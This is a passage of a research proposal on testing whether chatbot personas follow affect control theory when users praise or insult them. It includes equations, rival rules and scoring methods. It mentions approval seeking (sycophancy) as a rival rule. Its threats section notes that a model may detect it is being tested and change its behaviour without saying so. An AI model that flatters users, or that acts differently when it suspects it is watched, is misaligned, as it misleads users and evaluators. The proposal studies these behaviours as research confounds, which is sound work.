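*Culture-Constrained Affective Consistency of Interpersonal Behavior* (2013) is the closest precedent with people. It filmed 60 pairs of people solving a problem together, divided the recordings into events, and rated how friendly, dominant and active each person was. It then used a computational model to test whether the behaviour fitted affect control theory. For chatbots, Mostafavi and Porter plotted deflection turn by turn in their customer-service example. Deflection rose when the customer complained and fell when the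 bot offered something. But the conversation was imagined, so the curve shows how the equations work, not how a real chatbot behaves.

### Five rules for the next reply

The first rule is to minimise deflection, with the persona's identity either fixed, as in the original theory, or able to change, as in BayesACT.

Deflection control has four main rivals. A model might return to the Assistant persona, with each reply a little more Assistant-like than the last, whatever the user does. It might imitate the recent context, matching a mixture of its own last reply and the user's tone. It might give whichever reply this user would like best. Or it might follow the latest instruction, playing the persona as described until someone tells it to stop. In that last case, praise and insults would have no effect, because neither is an instruction.

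With a friendly, competent persona and a polite user, all five rules predict much the same reply, so the experiment needs personas unlike the Assistant and users who are not always polite.

### Choosing personas and users

The personas should come from different parts of EPA space. A harsh critic is bad and powerful, and a timid apprentice is probably good and weak. The researchers could use a shoplifter as the bad and weak persona. Hoey and colleagues give its profile as roughly −2.1, −1.3 and −0.2.

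Weak personas are hard to test with the theory's existing data. Heise's *Empirically Investigating Determinants of Normative Processes* reports that only 8% of the verbs in the largest study of impression formation had negative potency, and those were only slightly weak. The dictionary therefore has few verbs for acts that would make a shoplifter seem weak again. Scoring whole replies helps, since a grovelling paragraph can seem weaker than any single verb. But the impression equations come almost entirely from stronger acts, so their predictions for weak personas are less trustworthy.

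If the actor, the behaviour and the object can each be high or low on three scales, there are 512 types of event, and testing them all would take a lot of work. Heise proposes a smaller set of 128 that still covers every pairing of two ratings evenly. Researchers could use it to choose combinations of user, message and persona, and have at least 20 people rate each element, which is his minimum for measuring a shared sentiment.

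The users should also differ in power, because the theory predicts that kindness makes a speaker seem slightly less good when the listener is powerful. In the equation that Mostafavi and Porter use, the product of the behaviour's evaluation and the object's potency has a coefficient of −0.05. Through this term alone, a compliment with an evaluation of 2.96 makes the speaker seem about 0.3 points less good when the listener has a potency of 2 than when the listener's potency is neutral. Heise links the term to sycophancy, among other things. There is no reason to expect a model that simply seeks approval to adjust for this effect, but an effect this small would take many conversations to detect.

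### Running the conversations

Before any conversation, the researchers would ask people and the model to rate the personas, users and messages. They would collect the model's ratings in separate sessions to keep them out of its context during the conversations.

Each conversation would open with several neutral messages, such as requests to review a poem, to establish how the persona normally replies. The researchers would then copy the conversation and continue each copy with a mild, moderate or extreme compliment or insult, or with another neutral message. Because the copies share a history, any consistent difference between their replies over many runs must come from that message. More neutral messages would follow to show whether the persona overshoots, recovers or stays changed.

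Hoey and colleagues' survey includes two strong messages with roughly equal and opposite goodness ratings: "You are an amazing tutor" (2.96, 2.5, 1.5) and "You are not an effective teaching tool!" (−2.65, 1.35, −0.13). The messages should follow a script, because a simulated user who reacted to the model would be responding to its departures from its persona.

The wholly neutral copies are essential because conversations change even without pressure. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), all six models offered less counter-evidence late in a conversation than early on. A critic might soften in the same way even if nobody flatters it.

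Models also tend to make unpleasant characters too pleasant from the start. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* that four models weakened negative emotion in discussions of climate change, often making the tone neutral or even positive. When Fazzi and colleagues asked for a negative mood, the results were often more than two points too pleasant on a standard mood scale. The researchers should therefore compare a disturbed critic with the same critic undisturbed, not with a standard for how harsh a critic ought to be.

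### A harsh critic is praised as kind

Suppose that a model plays a harsh critic and a student thanks it for being such a kind and gentle reader. The theory has an equation for combining a trait with an identity, which Mostafavi, Porter and Robinson (2022), in *Using Context-Dependent Embedding to Derive Fundamental Sentiments*, give for evaluation as:

Combined Eval = 0.62 Mₑ − 0.14 Mₚ − 0.18 Mₐ + 0.50 Iₑ − 0.17

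Here M is the trait and I is the identity. If "harsh" is rated −2.0, 1.2 and 0.8 and "critic" has an evaluation of −0.5, a harsh critic has an evaluation of about −2.0.

For an act towards a student with an evaluation of 1.5, and with the act neutral in activity, Heise's simplified impression equation gives the goodness of the critic's best next act as:

b = (f + 0.25 − 0.44t) / 0.605

In an undisturbed conversation, the impression t equals the fundamental sentiment f, so the usual reply has an evaluation of −1.4. Suppose the praise makes the critic seem one point better than usual and an insult would make it seem one point worse.

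The other rules also need assumptions. The Assistant has the evaluation of a "virtual assistant", 1.80, which implies a usual act of 2.1. A model that returns to its usual act closes a fifth of the gap to 2.1 with each reply. A model that imitates the user gives 70% of the weight to its own last reply and 30% to the user's message, except after a neutral message, when it repeats its last reply. The user would most enjoy a reply of 2.0.

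| Rule | Reply to praise | Reply to the next neutral message | Reply to an insult instead of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deflection, fixed identity | −2.2 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Minimise deflection, moving identity (α = 1, β = 0.89) | −1.4 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Return to the Assistant | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Imitate the recent context | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| Seek approval | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Obey the latest instruction | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

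Only deflection control with a fixed identity makes the critic harsher after praise. An insult alone would be a poor test, because the critic softens to −0.7 whether it is restoring its identity or turning into the Assistant. If the researchers also try praise, they can easily tell the two apart, because a critic that is turning into the Assistant softens after praise too.

The row for a moving identity shows why the neutral messages matter. With β at 0.89, the critic's identity shifts just enough to cancel the correction, so its reply to praise is the same as if the model were only following its instructions. The shift shows up in the reply to the next, neutral message, which is milder than usual.

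Some rules can only be told apart under other conditions. Approval seeking and a return to the Assistant both soften the critic. But if the user says at the start that they love savage reviews, approval seeking should make the critic harsher, while a return to the Assistant should still make it milder. To separate obedience from deflection control, the user could ask for a single gentle review, as with the bully who is told to help a student once.

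The timid apprentice helps distinguish imitation from a return to the Assistant. With a meek user, an apprentice that imitates the user stays meek, while one that is becoming the Assistant grows more confident. But an apprentice who gives in to a demanding user fits both approval seeking and deflection control, so telling those two apart requires a powerful persona.

### Turning replies into EPA scores

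To compare a reply with these predictions, researchers must first convert it into three numbers, its EPA ratings. In 2022, Mostafavi, Porter and Robinson automated part of this work with BERT. They took an existing dictionary of 929 identities, 814 behaviours and 660 modifiers (traits and moods) and generated sentences such as "Happy employee greets bossy employer". BERT turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and they trained a small added network to convert that list into EPA ratings for the five concepts in the sentence. To rate a new word, they put it in many such sentences and averaged the results. "Fight", which was not in the dictionary as a behaviour, was rated −2.07, 1.02 and 2.60.

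Using whole sentences lets the program distinguish uses of a word. People rate a judge as good (1.15) but judging someone as bad (−1.83), and the program reproduced both ratings closely. For 122 behaviours absent from its training data, its estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.87 for evaluation, 0.80 for potency and 0.79 for activity.

However, the program's average error for the evaluation of a behaviour was 0.73, about as large as the correction of 0.7 or 0.8 in the worked example, so a single reply scored this way would show very little. Averaging over many replies would remove random errors, and comparing copies of the same conversation would cancel any constant bias. The program also rates concepts in stock sentences, so someone would first have to decide whether a critic's three paragraphs amounted to "criticise", "mock" or "advise".

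A current language model can score the text directly. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), GPT-5.5 rated how far each of 1,209 messages from human participants agreed with a statement. It received only the statement and that one message, without the experimental condition or the stage of the conversation. The study used a separate measure based on embeddings as a check.

A judge in the persona experiment could work the same way, rating how good, powerful and lively each reply is as an act towards the user, without seeing the user's message. Such a judge may miss sarcasm, so the researchers could have a second judge read the message too. They could then have people rate a sample of replies and check which judge's ratings are closer to the human ones.

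They should also score the critic's verdict separately from its manner. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared replies to users who did and did not express emotion. Replies to emotional users showed significantly more empathy in all 49 combinations of model and emotion, and significantly more hedging in 35. Replies that disagreed with the user also contained a good deal of empathy. A critic could therefore reject a tearful student's poem just as firmly while sounding much kinder. With a single score, the critic would appear to have partly given in, although only its manner had changed.

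### Estimating α and β

For any values of α and β, the equations of Hoey and colleagues give a probability distribution over the next act. Researchers can therefore calculate the probability of each reply the model actually gave, and search for the α and β that make a set of training conversations most probable.

The two parameters leave different traces in the data. The average reply depends only on the ratio β²/α, which determines how far the identity moves towards an impression. If the later replies suggest that it moved 44% of the way, the ratio is 0.44 / 0.56, or 0.79. The size of α comes from how widely the replies scatter around their average. In the one-scale example:

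α = 2 × 0.605² × s²

where s is the standard deviation of the replies' evaluations. The default α of 1 implies a standard deviation of about 1.2. If the replies varied by only 0.4, α would be about 0.12 and, with the same ratio, β would be about 0.3.

Scoring errors also add scatter, which would make affect control seem weaker than it is. The researchers would need to score the same replies several times with different judges, measure the scatter these errors add, and subtract it. They would also have to keep the model's randomness setting fixed, since raising it would increase α without changing the persona.

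The rival rules also have parameters to fit, namely the speed of return to the Assistant, the weights in imitation and the strength of approval seeking. The researchers would fit every rule to the same conversations, then compare how probable each rule made the replies in conversations they had set aside. Those conversations should involve personas that did not appear in the fitting, because a rule can predict more of the harsh critic's replies just by having learned that this critic is harsh.

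A real model may well combine several rules, so the researchers should test whether adding deflection control improves on the predictions of the other four rules together. Before testing any chat model, they should also generate artificial conversations from each rule and check that their method identifies the rule that produced each conversation.

### Threats to validity

If the same model writes and scores the replies, it may recognise its own style or have the same blind spots in both tasks. Using a judge model from a different developer helps, but models share many biases, so human ratings are still needed. The human ratings also let the researchers correct overly extreme ratings, like those Combs and colleagues found, before calculating deflection.

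Asking the persona how it sees itself can provide some information. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that altering eight models' internal activity changed their ratings of their own wellbeing by an average of 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 9, and changed three other ratings by about one point. But a question about feelings might disturb the persona, so the safest method is to ask it in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy.

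It is also unclear whose sentiments to use. People rated "critic" with a human in mind, and might feel differently about an AI that plays one. The researchers could calculate deflection separately with human ratings of a critic, human ratings of an AI critic and the model's own ratings. They would have to name the main analysis in advance, because there is a fair chance that one of the three will support the theory by luck.

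A model might also detect that it is being tested. Real users rarely praise a harsh review for being gentle, and a model that detected the test might exaggerate its persona or abandon it. Its training text probably also includes descriptions of affect control theory, so it could produce the expected result by imitating them. The researchers could hide the events in longer, realistic tasks and avoid the theory's vocabulary. They could also check whether the effect disappears when the model's written reasoning mentions a test, although a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

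The last threat is BayesACT's flexibility. In the worked example, changing β alone lets it predict any reply to the praise between −2.2 and −0.5. Low deflection is also weak evidence, because in simulations by Hoey and colleagues, agents that could revise their view of each other reached a deflection at least as low as Interact's, although Interact knew both identities from the start. The researchers should estimate one pair of values for each chat model and use it for every persona and message. They should also leave out practical goals unless they specify them beforehand, because such goals could explain almost any reply.

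### Results that would count against the theory

If the critic's identity is fixed, its next act should be about 0.7 points harsher for each point by which it seems too good. Any of three results would count against the original theory: larger compliments do not produce larger corrections, the critic corrects insults but accepts praise, or the critic grows kinder after praise and stays kind.

BayesACT could explain the last of these results with a high β, but no value of β produces a critic whose reply to the praise and later replies are all at the usual −1.4. Under BayesACT, an unchanged first reply means the identity has moved, so the later replies should be milder. BayesACT would also fail if each persona needed its own β, or if it predicted new personas no better than the four rivals did.

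If a persona did not react at all, researchers would need to check whether the model's impression of itself had changed, because otherwise it would have had nothing to correct. The model would lack the corrective step that gives the theory its name only if its impression had changed and its replies had not.

Defenders of the theory could still blame the instruments. Heise lists several reasons why a prediction may fail even if people act to confirm their sentiments, including ratings from the wrong culture, chance errors in the ratings, faulty equations and misused words. The best way to check is to have people play the same personas and receive the same messages in text. If the method detects graded corrections in people but not in the model, the instruments are probably not at fault. If it detects them in neither, the experiment would reveal little about chat models and would raise a question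 about the theory's account of people.
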